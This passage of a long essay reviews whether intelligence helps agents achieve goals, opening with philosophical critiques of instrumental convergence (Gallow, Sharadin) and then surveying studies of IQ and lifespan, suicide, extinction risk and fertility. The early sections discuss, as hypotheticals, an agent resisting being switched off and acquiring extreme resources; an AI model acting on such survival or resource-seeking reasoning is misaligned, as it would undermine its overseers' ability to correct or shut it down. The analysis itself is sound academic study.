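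The game shows that keeping choices open isn't the same as staying alive, but the game is unusual. Outside it, death usually ends a person's choices, and staying safe leaves most of them open. Gallow would reply that he has no sensible way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often survival and choice go together. For humans, at least, they seem to go together nearly always.

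Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely.

### The objection about long sequences

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper for comment, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader objected that instrumental convergence is a claim about how often good plans begin with a certain kind of step, which a comparison of two whole plans can't settle. The reader described an agent that takes a million steps, each of which changes the world slightly. If the agent instead spent its first step improving its technology, every later step would change the world more. Gallow's proof shows that any particular sequence beginning with the improvement is as likely as not to be better than any particular sequence without it. But nearly all the best sequences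 could still begin with the improvement.

The objection seems right about that result. In the off-switch example, each comparison between two outcomes is even, yet 80% of the best plans begin with staying on. Gallow answered that two of his biases have opposite effects here. An early step that opens up more choices is more likely to be chosen because more plans start with it, but less likely if those plans leave more to chance. He said he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

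The reader then proposed a version in which chance plays no role and improving technology doesn't change the number of actions available. On Gallow's assumptions, improving technology should have no advantage here, because it leads to as many complete histories as any other first step, and each history's value is independent of the others'. The reader's conclusion therefore depends on similar outcomes having similar values. If they do, larger changes are useful because they let the agent reach outcomes that are substantially different from its starting point, and one of those is more likely to be very good.

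Other readers criticised the independence assumption, arguing that agents should value similar worlds similarly. Human goals surely work this way, since a gardener who would be delighted with 1,000 tulips would not be horrified by 1,001. So the independence assumption, which few real goals would satisfy, may partly explain why Gallow found no bias towards technology or resources. But another reader pointed out that both sides face a problem, because any way of assigning probabilities to possible goals is arbitrary unless it reflects how agents actually acquire them.

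### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether we can say that survival or resources "help" with a goal without first explaining what helping means. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. He then examines a dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis, which holds that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

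If promoting a goal means making success more probable, we need a baseline to compare the action with. Neither doing nothing nor not taking that action works in every case. Sharadin considers a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he contacts anyone. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing would. Suppose instead that a letter to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and Artie would write to one if he didn't write to the other. Then writing to the head of department guarantees success, but success is no more probable than if he hadn't written that letter.

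Comparing the probability of achieving a goal just before and after an action also fails to show whether the action serves that goal. Suppose Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance of tenure is about 91%. If he publishes only occasionally, his chance falls to 75%, so this comparison would imply that publishing occasionally works against his goal. But it is far better than publishing nothing, which would leave him with a 0.1% chance.

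Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between two specified actions. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. This limits what the convergence thesis can show. Whatever a man called Brett wants, short of death, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this doesn't give us grounds to expect him to eat people unless those are his only choices.

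Similarly, having extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents will have to choose between those two. A preference for extreme over moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals don't support it. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

Some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, have no natural stopping point. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that even when having a vast amount of something is more useful than having a moderate amount, *trying* to get it may not be, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways. He asks only whether there are reasons to try, and thinks that any such reasons are likely to be very weak.

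On the main rival account, an action promotes a goal when it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. Counting a grain of sand promotes the goal of counting all the sand on a beach, but acquiring extra resources doesn't, because having them isn't part of a complete count. On this account alone, sharpening a pencil wouldn't promote the goal of writing a letter, which seems wrong. Sharadin notes that supporters usually also count raising the probability of success, which he thinks brings back the problem of choosing a comparison.

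His worked example is resources, though he says the argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour. Survival seems to be a harder case for him. A person with pneumonia may have to choose between treatment and death, and an agent facing shutdown may have to choose between staying on and switching off. If either has a goal that they must achieve themselves at a later date, surviving clearly makes success more likely. But this gives them a reason to survive only for as long as the goal requires it. A man who wants to see his daughter married in June has a good reason to get his pneumonia treated in January, but the wedding gives him no reason to try to live to 150 afterwards.

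## Intelligence and the length of a person's life

Nearly everyone has some reason to want a long life, so lifespan is a good test of the claim that intelligence helps people reach their goals. If the claim is true, people with higher intelligence test scores should live longer on average, and they do. But several of the possible explanations have nothing to do with planning well.

### The Scottish children born in 1936

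On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave a 45-minute reasoning test to the children born in 1936. About 94% of the age group, 70,805 children, took it. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, matched the scores of 66,616 of them to official records nearly seventy years later, by which time 25,460 had died.

Their main result is a hazard ratio of 0.80 for each standard deviation of test score, which is about 15 IQ points. The hazard is the rate at which people of a given age die, and the ratio compares the rates of two groups. If 10 in every 1,000 people with an IQ of 100 die in a particular year, a hazard ratio of 0.80 implies about 8 deaths per 1,000 people of the same age with an IQ of 115. Another 15 points multiplies the rate by 0.80 again, to 6.4.

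Death rates among adults roughly double with every eight years of age, so a 20% lower death rate is about that of people two and a half years younger, and it lengthens life by much less than 20%. *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) as showing that 15 extra IQ points bring a 24% increase in lifespan. That would add 18 years to a life of 75. The figure is almost certainly a misreading of a 24% lower risk of death, which is what Čukić and colleagues report from a meta-analysis on the same subject.

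About 65% of the top-scoring fifth of the Scottish children were still alive at 79, compared with about 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth. That is a large gap, but outcomes still varied widely within each group. The death rate fell fairly steadily from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest, so the result doesn't just reflect the poor health of a few children with very low scores. Men in the top tenth died at half the rate of men in the bottom tenth, and for women the ratio was 0.41. The link between scores and death rates was slightly stronger up to the age of 65 than afterwards.

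The Scottish findings are typical. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* describes a meta-analysis of 16 cohort studies, which found a 21% lower risk of death for each additional standard deviation of intelligence measured in childhood, and a 25% lower risk when it was measured in young adulthood.

War may be an exception to the link between intelligence and longer life. Čukić and colleagues mention an older Scottish cohort in which the link was weaker for men than for women, possibly because many of the more intelligent men died on active service in the Second World War. If so, perhaps whatever helps intelligent men survive in peacetime also qualified them for dangerous duties.

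### What they died of

*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) examined death certificates from the same generation, in a sample of 65,765 people. The table gives the hazard ratios per standard deviation of childhood test score. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no link.

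| Cause of death | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lung and other respiratory disease | 0.72 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Heart disease (coronary) | 0.75 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Stroke | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Injury | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Cancers linked to smoking | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Diseases of the digestive system | 0.82 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Dementia | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Suicide | 0.87 | 0.74–1.02 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

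Smoking makes the diseases at the top of the table more likely, and lung cancer taken alone had a ratio of 0.75. Cancers that smoking doesn't cause are at the bottom. Breast, prostate and ovarian cancer had no clear link with childhood scores, and people can do relatively little to avoid them.

Skin cancer, by contrast, may be more common among more intelligent people. A study of more than a million Swedish conscripts found more of it among men with higher scores. Calvin and colleagues found no significant link in their own data, and suggest this is because the Scots they studied grew up before cheap flights to hot countries. If that is the reason, the same advantages that bring safer work and better doctors can also increase sun exposure by helping people pay for holidays abroad.

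### Four explanations

The explanation closest to the usefulness claim is that intelligent people look after themselves better. *American Dreaming?*, an evaluation of theories about health inequality, sets out a strong version of this idea. In this version, living healthily requires people to find information, weigh it up and make a plan that suits their circumstances. Those who do this well stay healthier, so intelligence might be the underlying cause of the health gap between social classes. *What genome-wide association studies reveal* (Deary, Harris and Hill, 2019) reviews evidence that more intelligent people are less likely to smoke or binge drink, and more likely to give up smoking, exercise and eat well.

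Smoking accounts for only part of the link. Calvin and colleagues had no record of who smoked among the children born in 1936, so they used another group of Scots born in the 1930s. Among people with the same smoking habits, the link between intelligence and death was weaker by 12% to 27% for most causes, by 40% for smoking-related cancers and by half for lung cancer. Asking people once whether they smoke is a crude measure of decades of behaviour, and diet and exercise change even more over a lifetime. Better records of these habits might therefore account for more of the link.

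Safer work and higher income could also lengthen lives. Many working-class men of this generation started work in mines and shipyards, and many women in factories or as cleaners. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for adult social position and self-rated health as well as smoking, the link weakened by 27% to 65%, depending on the cause of death.

That adjustment is hard to interpret. Suppose a miner's son does well at school, becomes a clerk and never breathes coal dust. His intelligence has lengthened his life, but comparing clerks only with other clerks would not show this. So if the link shrinks when researchers allow for occupation, intelligence may still protect people by getting them safer jobs. Part of the clerk's advantage may come from schools and employers rewarding high scorers, as with the earnings that Hauser studied, rather than from planning well.

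But parents' social class comes before the test, so it could raise both the child's score and later health. Calvin and colleagues had details of family background for 4,031 of the children, including the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school. Allowing for these weakened the links by 7% to 26%, so parents' wealth seems to explain a minority of the effect. However, these measures would miss a violent father with a good job, and *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* notes that few studies have examined early surroundings thoroughly.

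A third explanation is that an intelligence test partly measures how well the whole body works, which researchers call system integrity. A quick mind and a sound heart might both come from a good constitution, without either causing the other. Čukić and colleagues point out that reaction time, which involves hardly any planning, accounts for much of the link between intelligence and mortality. They add that a less mental measure of the body's condition would test the idea better.

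The cancer results fit this explanation poorly. A generally sound body should also give some protection against breast or prostate cancer, but high scorers seem to have almost no such protection. The explanation could still be right about the heart and lungs, since a good constitution may not protect every organ equally.

Finally, illness could both lower test scores and shorten life. This clearly matters in older people, because a failing memory is often a symptom of the disease that later kills someone. Chervenick, Willard and Turiano (2025), in *Mortality Across Adulthood*, studied 4,152 Americans and found that those whose memory had declined were 50% more likely to die over the next seven years. Results vary, though, and *Verbal Fluency Selectively Predicts Survival in Old and Very Old Age* attributes this to differences in which abilities researchers test and how they calculate decline.

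Heart disease at 70 can't cause a low score at 11, but both could result from something that happened before or soon after birth. Calvin and colleagues adjusted for height and physical disability, which made little further difference, and adjusting for conditions around birth also had little effect in other studies. These adjustments would not account for an early illness that harmed the brain and the arteries without affecting growth, but such an illness would have to be common to explain a gradient across the whole range of scores.

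### Twins and genes

Researchers can hold family background constant by comparing twins, who usually grow up in the same home. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If the more intelligent twin tends to live longer in fraternal pairs but not in identical pairs, genes probably explain the link between intelligence and lifespan.

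In *The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic*, Arden, Luciano and colleagues (2015) studied about 1,400 pairs of twins from the United States, Sweden and Denmark. They found a weak correlation of 0.12 between intelligence and lifespan. Among fraternal twins, a twin who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence than the other lived 0.25 standard deviations longer on average. Among identical twins the figure was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. They calculated that genes account for 95% of the link in the combined sample, and for 84% to 86% in the three samples taken separately.

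"Mostly genetic" is compatible with the first explanation because, as Arden and colleagues say, the genes may act through health choices or income. If a woman's genes help her understand how to take her blood pressure tablets, and she lives longer because she takes them properly, the calculation counts those extra years as genetic.

The identical twins are harder to explain if intelligence itself lengthens life, because the cleverer twin should then live longer too, whatever made her cleverer. But the gap between identical twins' scores is usually small, and some of it is luck on the day of the test, so a benefit would be hard to detect. The margin of error around 0.04 extends to about 0.14, so a modest effect is still possible.

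The samples also have weaknesses. The Swedish twins were tested at an average age of 66 and the Danish twins at 76, when illness may already have lowered some scores. The Danish twins, who account for much of the result, had all survived to at least 70. The American twins were tested as young recruits, when illness was less likely to have lowered their scores, and the cleverer twin was no more likely than the other to live longer. However, a different analysis of the same men suggested a genetic link. Deary and colleagues report that twin studies differ on how much of the association is genetic.

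Researchers can now also look at DNA directly. Deary and colleagues describe a genetic correlation of 0.36 between intelligence and the age at which people's parents died. Studies often use parents' age at death because most of the volunteers are still alive. Many of the genetic variants that go with higher scores also go with longer lives. The correlation would be the same whether the variants improve health, and through it scores, improve scores, and through them health, or improve brain and body separately.

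Researchers use Mendelian randomisation to try to separate them. Chance determines which genetic variants a child gets from each parent, so people who inherit more of the variants linked to intelligence are a little like the treatment group in an experiment. If they turn out healthier, intelligence may be the reason, provided that the variants affect health in no other way. Deary and colleagues report mixed results. One study of about 110,000 people found no effect of intelligence or education on weight, blood pressure, heart disease or diabetes. A larger study found signs that intelligence lowers body weight and the risk of Alzheimer's disease and helps people give up smoking. But if the system integrity explanation is right, the same genes build both a good brain and a good heart, so the variants do affect health in other ways. Statistical checks can catch some of these effects, but probably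 not all.

The most recent large study, *Heterogeneous associations of polygenic indices of 35 traits with mortality* (Lahtinen, Kaprio and colleagues, 2026), followed 40,097 Finnish adults, 5,948 of whom died. A polygenic index adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The death rate was 9% lower for each standard deviation higher on the index for education. Parents provide a home as well as genes, and a bookish mother may give all her children a safer start whichever of her genes they inherit. Comparing siblings removes most of this influence, and these comparisons gave broadly similar results across the 35 traits.

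When Lahtinen and colleagues allowed for people's smoking, weight, drinking, depression, schooling and self-rated health, and for the genetic indices for those traits, the genetic index for education no longer predicted death. This is consistent with the genes acting through ordinary habits and circumstances rather than by giving people a sounder constitution. But self-rated health partly reflects the body's condition, so the result doesn't rule that out. The index was also almost unrelated to death rates after the age of 80. Because it is an index for education rather than intelligence, it may also reflect patience or a liking for school.

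### Suicide

Most people who died in these studies would rather have lived. Suicide rates reflect whether people want to stay alive as well as how well they manage to. Kant thought that people who cultivate their reason often become discontented, so one might expect more suicide among the intelligent.

We can learn little about intelligence in general from the early evidence that seemed to link it to suicide. Batty, Kivimäki and colleagues (2018), in *Psychosocial characteristics as potential predictors of suicide in adults*, describe research from more than sixty years ago in which Cambridge students with distinguished degrees later had a higher suicide rate than other Cambridge men. These men were a tiny and unusual group. Other researchers found higher suicide rates in countries with higher average test scores, but countries differ in many other ways, including how willing officials are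 to record a death as suicide.

Studies that follow large numbers of people mostly find the opposite. *Low intelligence test scores in 18 year old men* (Gunnell, Magnusson and Rasmussen, 2005) followed 987,308 Swedish men for 5 to 26 years after their tests for military service, and 2,811 of them died by suicide. The risk was two to three times higher among men with the lowest scores than among those with the highest. Logic test scores had the strongest link to suicide, with the risk 12% lower for each extra point. The risk was greatest among low scorers whose parents were well educated. Perhaps these men suffered from falling short of their families' expectations, in which case the harm came from the comparison rather than from low ability itself.

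*How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior* (Hansson Bittár, Falkstedt and Sörberg Wallin, 2020) followed 48,738 Swedish men to age 59 and counted both suicide attempts and suicides. Men in the lowest of five intelligence bands had about six times the risk of those in the highest, and the link was nearly as strong in their fifties as in their twenties. Adjusting for their parents' occupations hardly changed it. Emotional control, rated by psychologists in an interview, was linked to risk about as strongly as intelligence over the whole period, but its link weakened as the men grew older.

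The pattern is much less clear outside these conscripts. Among the Scots born in 1936, Calvin and colleagues found a lower risk of suicide in higher-scoring men but no link in women, although too few deaths occurred to rule one out. *Childhood cognitive ability and self-harm and suicide in later life* reports that people with higher childhood ability were less likely to harm themselves in middle and old age, but no less likely to die by suicide. Batty and colleagues also mention a British cohort born in 1958 that showed no link, and a smaller study in which the link vanished once the researchers allowed for school performance.

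In some groups, higher intelligence may go with a greater risk of suicide or self-harm. *Suicidal risk and psychopathological profiles in adolescents with neurodevelopmental disorders* found higher average intelligence scores among the young patients at risk than among the others, and cites similar findings about autistic people. *Depression severity and verbal comprehension in children and adolescents* cites a study in which girls and women with higher scores were more likely to harm themselves without suicidal intent. HealthDay's *Young Men With the Lowest IQs at Higher Risk of Suicide* reports that the usual link between lower intelligence and suicide attempts was absent among Swedish men with psychosis. Some young people may suffer more because they understand how they differ from their classmates, but this explanation is a guess, and the findings come from small or special groups.

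Even the Swedish results don't show that intelligent men value life more. The explanation Batty and colleagues find most convincing is that people with lower scores have more trouble finding practical solutions in a crisis, which would fit the strong result for the logic test. Two men might be equally desperate about their debts, but one knows how to negotiate with his creditors and the other sees no way out. They may care equally about being alive, and both want the distress to stop. If this explanation is right, the difference between them is their skill at finding ways to achieve what they want, as the usefulness claim would predict.

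They may also differ in how often they face such a crisis, since men with higher scores tend to have more secure jobs. Circumstances certainly affect suicide rates, which rose among men in England and Wales during the Depression of the 1930s and fell during both world wars, too quickly for a change in intelligence to be the cause. Fewer than 3 in every 1,000 men in the study by Gunnell and colleagues died by suicide, so we can infer little from their deaths about how much the rest wanted to live.

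### Living longer and valuing life more

Suppose two women smoke and both want to stop, but only the cleverer one succeeds, because she works out when she is most tempted and avoids those situations. That would support the usefulness claim. But suppose the other woman never wanted to stop, because she enjoys smoking and doesn't much mind whether she reaches 85. Then she hasn't failed at anything by continuing to smoke. A register of deaths would look the same in both cases, and most studies of health behaviour contain too little information about people's wishes to tell them apart.

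Having more to live for can also lengthen a person's life. A lawyer who looks forward to thirty comfortable years of retirement has a better reason to give up cigarettes than a labourer who expects to spend his retirement in pain. If she is more careful, it may be because her survival serves more of her other goals, as the pursuit claim suggests, because she is better at being careful, or because she has a stronger love of life. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask people what they would give up for an extra year of life, and why, and compare people with similar prospects but different test scores, which the cohort studies didn't do.

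These findings give the usefulness claim moderate support for survival. Higher childhood test scores are consistently linked to longer life, and family wealth doesn't explain most of the link. It is still uncertain how much of it comes from better decisions, and comparing people within one country can't show whether intelligence protects them from dangers they all share. Calvin and colleagues suggest that the link may be weaker in later generations, because fewer people smoke or work with toxic dust. A decline of this kind would mean that less intelligent people had become safer, and it wouldn't be evidence that intelligent people cared less about their lives.

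## Intelligence and the survival of humanity

A woman with a bad cough persuades her doctor to prescribe an antibiotic in case she has pneumonia. Taking it probably makes her a little safer. If millions of people do the same, bacteria become resistant, and the drug may fail when one of them does have pneumonia.

Intelligence could lengthen each person's life and still make human extinction more likely. The link between test scores and longer life doesn't rule this out, because it comes from comparing people who all faced the same wars and epidemics.

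Humanity has no goals of its own, so its extinction would count against the usefulness claim only if people want humanity to continue, or at least want their grandchildren to live. Most people probably do. If their intelligence helps them get most other things but makes this one less likely, it works against something they care about a great deal.

### Torres's argument

In *If Only We Were Smarter!*, Torres (2010) argues from history that growing intelligence has put humanity in more danger. *Homo habilis*, which Torres counts as the first human, had a larger brain than its ancestors and appeared at about the same time as the first stone tools. Toolmaking then seems to have favoured larger brains, which in turn led to better tools. About 300,000 years ago people began to join several parts into one tool, a skill Torres links to language. Later, large animals died out in many places that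 humans reached, although a changing climate probably contributed. Torres puts the extinction rate in 2010 at roughly 100 times its normal level.

Average IQ scores have also risen in industrial countries (the Flynn effect), and in the same period people acquired the means to destroy civilisation. Torres cites unnamed experts who put the chance that humanity will destroy itself within a century at 25% to 50%. These figures are the experts' judgements and are now sixteen years old. Torres concludes that there is "an apparently strong correlation" between people's intellectual and destructive powers.

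Torres criticizes, among other claims, Bostrom and Sandberg's statement in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that society's pressing problems "would be more readily solved if its members were smarter, wiser, or more creative". Bostrom and Sandberg are discussing the worry that drugs or other methods for improving the mind would only start an arms race. But a chemist who uses a better memory to develop a vaccine helps people she will never meet. Bostrom and Sandberg call this a positive externality, meaning a benefit to people who had no part in the decision.

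They offer no evidence for the sentence, and the word "wiser" makes it easier to accept, since we would hardly call people wise if they wrecked their own society. Torres points out that most writers who make this kind of claim mention only intelligence.

### One history

Torres could be right, and so could Bostrom and Sandberg, if greater intelligence leads to both larger problems and better solutions. The outcome would then depend on whether the problems grow faster than the solutions improve. We can't learn this from a correlation across human history, because intelligence, technology, population, energy use and written knowledge all increased together. There is only one human history, so we can't compare it with one in which people became more intelligent but stayed few in number or never found coal.

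The timing also fits Torres's explanation badly. Destructive power grew most in the last few centuries, from muskets to hydrogen bombs, too short a time for much genetic change in the brain. The Flynn effect did happen in this period, but Torres thinks it has environmental causes, including technology. If so, some of the influence runs from technology to intelligence. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb didn't have to be cleverer than Archimedes, because they could start from what thousands of people had already worked out.

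Building the bomb still required intelligence, and no animal without language could have done it. But people slightly more intelligent than we are wouldn't necessarily be in more danger, since they might be quicker to see what a weapon could lead to and to agree not to build it.

Richard Heinberg's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (Resilience, 2025) makes a case similar to Torres's, arguing that clever people neglect problems that call for restraint. Heinberg thinks the simple solution to global warming is to extract less fossil fuel, but people prefer to invent machines that capture carbon. He also cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal had led to more mining. This is a fair warning about inventions that make a harmful activity cheaper, but other inventions make restraint easier. A country with cheap solar panels, for example,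 gives up less when it stops burning coal. One reader blamed fossil fuels rather than intelligence, saying that without them intelligence could have damaged only a few regions at a time. Another replied that the European powers of the seventeenth century did plenty of damage without fossil fuels.

The growth that produced the bomb also produced modern medicine. Vaccination ended smallpox, and people in nearly every country now live much longer than their ancestors did in 1800. Torres's history leaves out most of what intelligence has done for survival. But longer lives don't show that the danger is small. Nor does the absence of an extinction from the human record, since no one would have survived to observe it.

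### Sagan and Mayr

Other species might offer the comparisons that human history lacks, but the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan disagreed about what those comparisons show. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), they debated whether it is worth searching for radio signals from other planets, which depends partly on how often evolution produces creatures that could send them.

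Sagan wrote that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes this. Eyes evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence evolved only once, among perhaps 50 billion species. If it were better to be smart, he thought, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart too. He could think of only two reasons why high intelligence is so rare. Natural selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species do well without it, or it might be extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

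An experiment on flies gives some support to the first reason, at least for simple learning. The New York Times (2008) described how the biologist Tadeusz Kawecki and his colleagues bred from flies that remembered which of two fruit jellies had contained bitter quinine. Within 15 generations the flies learned in under an hour what had taken their ancestors many hours, but their larvae fared worse when competing with another strain for scarce food. Since flies can evolve faster learning so quickly, their ancestors' slowness suggests that it usually does a fly more harm than good.

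Sagan replied that bacteria and other single-celled organisms did evolve intelligence, because some of their descendants are human. He also objected that Mayr treated Earth as a fair sample when counting the species without high intelligence, but not when considering that high intelligence had evolved on the only inhabited planet we know of, with billions of years to spare. This objection seems fair, because whether Earth is good evidence about other planets shouldn't depend on which side it supports.

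How often a trait evolves is a separate question from how long the species that have it survive. High intelligence could be rare because it is hard to evolve and still protect any species that has it. A trait can also help its bearers leave more descendants than their rivals for thousands of generations before it drives the whole species extinct.

Sagan put the chance of an asteroid impact that would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 2,000 per century, and argued that natural selection removes civilisations that can't detect and deflect asteroids. Mayr called this unrealistic, asking how selection could make the survivors of earlier impacts develop electronics. It couldn't, but Sagan needs only the weaker claim that a civilisation that never develops the technology will eventually be hit. At his rate that would take about 200,000 years on average, so for a long time technology itself could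 be the greater danger. Sagan noted that the civilisation with radio telescopes had also been at the forefront of weapons technology.

People often credit Mayr with a much darker view. Chomsky (2010), in *Human intelligence and the environment*, told an audience that Mayr had "basically argued" that intelligence is "a kind of lethal mutation", and Heinberg, in Resilience, presents this as Mayr's own conclusion. The phrase does not appear in the printed debate. Mayr's closest statement there is that civilisations are inevitably short-lived. He counted at least 20 in the last 10,000 years, only one of which had learned to send signals into space. But a people can survive the end of its civilisation. The Maya abandoned many of their cities, and millions of their descendants are alive today.

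Chomsky adds that bacteria and beetles are far more numerous than mammals, which he takes as a sign that success declines as intelligence rises. But body size explains much of the difference in numbers. A field can feed more beetles than cows because each beetle needs less food, however intelligent the cows are.

### Safer people in a more dangerous world

Human history and other species cannot settle the question, but simple arithmetic shows how both sides could be right about the facts. In an imaginary world, everyone has a 2% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, and no single disaster can kill everyone. Then scientists learn to control microbes. Their discoveries cut each person's yearly risk to 1.25% but also create a 0.2% yearly risk that an engineered disease will kill the whole population.

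Each person's total risk of death is now about 1.45% a year, down from 2%. If the risk stays constant, people can expect to live about another 69 years on average, instead of 50. Someone who cared only about her own survival would welcome the change.

To last 500 years, humanity has to avoid the shared disaster every year. The chance of that is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37%. Before the discoveries, humanity's chance of lasting that long was almost 100%, because separate deaths at a rate of 2% would never wipe out humanity as long as enough children were born.

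The table adds two rows for Torres's range, converting a 25% or 50% chance of extinction per century into a yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Each person's total yearly risk | Humanity's chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the discoveries) | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 1.45% | 37% |
| 0.29% (25% per century) | 1.53% | 24% |
| 0.69% (50% per century) | 1.93% | 3% |

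Even in the last row, each person is slightly safer than before the discoveries. People can therefore live longer even in a very dangerous world, and recorded death rates would only fall until the disaster came. Many years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, because with a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, humanity would still have about an 85% chance of surviving 80 years.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the danger never changes. If people learned to prevent the disease after a century, their chance of surviving until then would be 82%, and this disease would not threaten them afterwards. Bostrom and Sandberg could be right because greater intelligence might shorten the dangerous period, but it might also bring the next dangerous discovery sooner.

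### Why intelligent people would choose this

Suppose 1,000 people live in this world and each decides separately whether to use the new technology. Using it lowers a person's own yearly risk by 0.75 percentage points and adds 0.0002 points to the risk of extinction. Each person's benefit is 3,750 times the harm she does to herself, so all 1,000 use it and together they create the full 0.2% risk of extinction.

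Selfishness is only part of the explanation. Even a woman who cared about the other 999 people as much as herself would find the total harm to them, 0.2 points, smaller than her own benefit of 0.75. She has left out the loss of everyone who would have been born later. They can't object or offer to pay her to stop, and she will never meet most of them.

A more dangerous technology also leaves people alive today worse off. If each user adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly extinction risk, that risk reaches 1% when everyone uses the technology. Each person's total risk is then about 2.24%, up from 2% before the technology. But anyone who gave it up alone would face a risk of about 2.98%, because she would lose its protection and still face nearly all the danger created by other users. So everyone keeps using it, much as two job candidates both pay for training that leaves neither ahead.

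Chomsky sees the same thing in business. He says that executives who campaign against limits on fossil fuels know they are threatening the lives of their own grandchildren. An executive who took this into account would lose business to a competitor, or lose her job to someone who ignored it. He explains financial crises similarly. A bank considers its gain from a loan but not the small chance that the loan will help bring down the whole system. He calls environmental damage a "lethal externality" because nobody can rescue the species the way taxpayers can rescue banks. His account points more to institutions than to human intelligence, though he sometimes blames the latter. He says that regulation prevented financial crises for decades after the 1930s, and bankers can't have been much less intelligent then.

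Malice is a different problem because a single person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If two million people knew how to destroy the world, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.2%. According to Gordon and Ragonese in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that a corrupt minority could misuse greater intelligence, so they think improving people's morals is more urgent. The philosopher John Harris objects that waiting would delay discoveries that save lives. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear may be what makes large moral improvements possible. That is a reason not to stop all such research, but it doesn't show that these improvements would come before a weapon that could destroy the world.

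When the danger comes from ordinary use, people can reduce it by agreement. Suppose everyone in the original example accepts safety rules that make the technology slightly less effective. Their separate risk rises from 1.25% to 1.35%, but the extinction risk falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. Each person's total risk drops to 1.37%, and humanity's chance of lasting 500 years rises to about 90%. Everyone gains, but anyone who secretly breaks the rules gains a little more. Intelligence would help people design the rules and catch those who break them, but it would also help rule-breakers avoid being caught. Experiments can test whether more intelligent people are also more willing to cooperate.

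## Intelligence and the number of children

For more than a century, some researchers have worried that intelligent people have too few children. In Victorian Britain, Francis Galton predicted that intelligence would decline because of changes in who was having children. He also coined the word "eugenics" for efforts to change a population by influencing who reproduces. The eugenics movement inspired laws under which governments in the United States, Germany and Scandinavia sterilised many people against their will.

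Part of the research on intelligence and family size grew out of this movement. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) describes how Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, all pioneers of statistics, studied the families of more and less able people to see whether ability would fall. In the 1930s the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that test scores would drop with each generation, but they rose by an average of about three points a decade.

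Some researchers still expect intelligence to decline. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2015), in *By their words ye shall know them*, argue that better surroundings have hidden a genetic decline, and they look for signs of it by tracking how often books published since 1850 use certain difficult words. This is weak evidence, because the words in books also depend on fashion and on what publishers think will sell.

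The usefulness claim is about whether intelligence helps people have the families they want. Whether a population's genes are changing is a separate question. To answer either, researchers first need to know how many children people with different intelligence scores have, and their results conflict.

### Who is counted, and when

In an invented example, 30% of the men in a lower-scoring group never have children and the fathers average 2.4 each, which gives 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.68 children per man. In a higher-scoring group, 15% are childless and the fathers average 2.1, which gives 0.85 × 2.1, or about 1.79. A researcher who interviewed only fathers would find more children per man in the lower-scoring group, but including the childless men would reverse the result. A small change in childlessness can easily reverse it again. If 25% of the men in the lower-scoring group were childless instead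 of 30%, that group would average 1.8 children per man and have more children by either count.

Studies can easily leave out childless people by accident. If a researcher tests schoolchildren and asks how many brothers and sisters they have, for example, the sample includes only families with at least one child. Kolk and Barclay add that nearly all earlier studies used surveys or school classes, where people with low scores are often missing, especially in secondary schools.

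The result also depends on the age at which researchers count children. Among the Swedish men Kolk and Barclay studied, fathers in the lowest-scoring group had their first child at 27.6 on average, and fathers in the highest-scoring group at 31. Before the age of 30, men with low scores had twice as many children as men with the highest scores, but by 45 the men with the highest scores had more.

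Population registers avoid most of these problems. They record births as they happen, so researchers don't have to rely on men to report how many children they have, and they include people who would never answer a survey. In Norway and Sweden, researchers can also link the registers to the intelligence tests that young men took before military service. The linked records provide much better evidence on men than surveys do, but they leave out women, because few or none took the tests.

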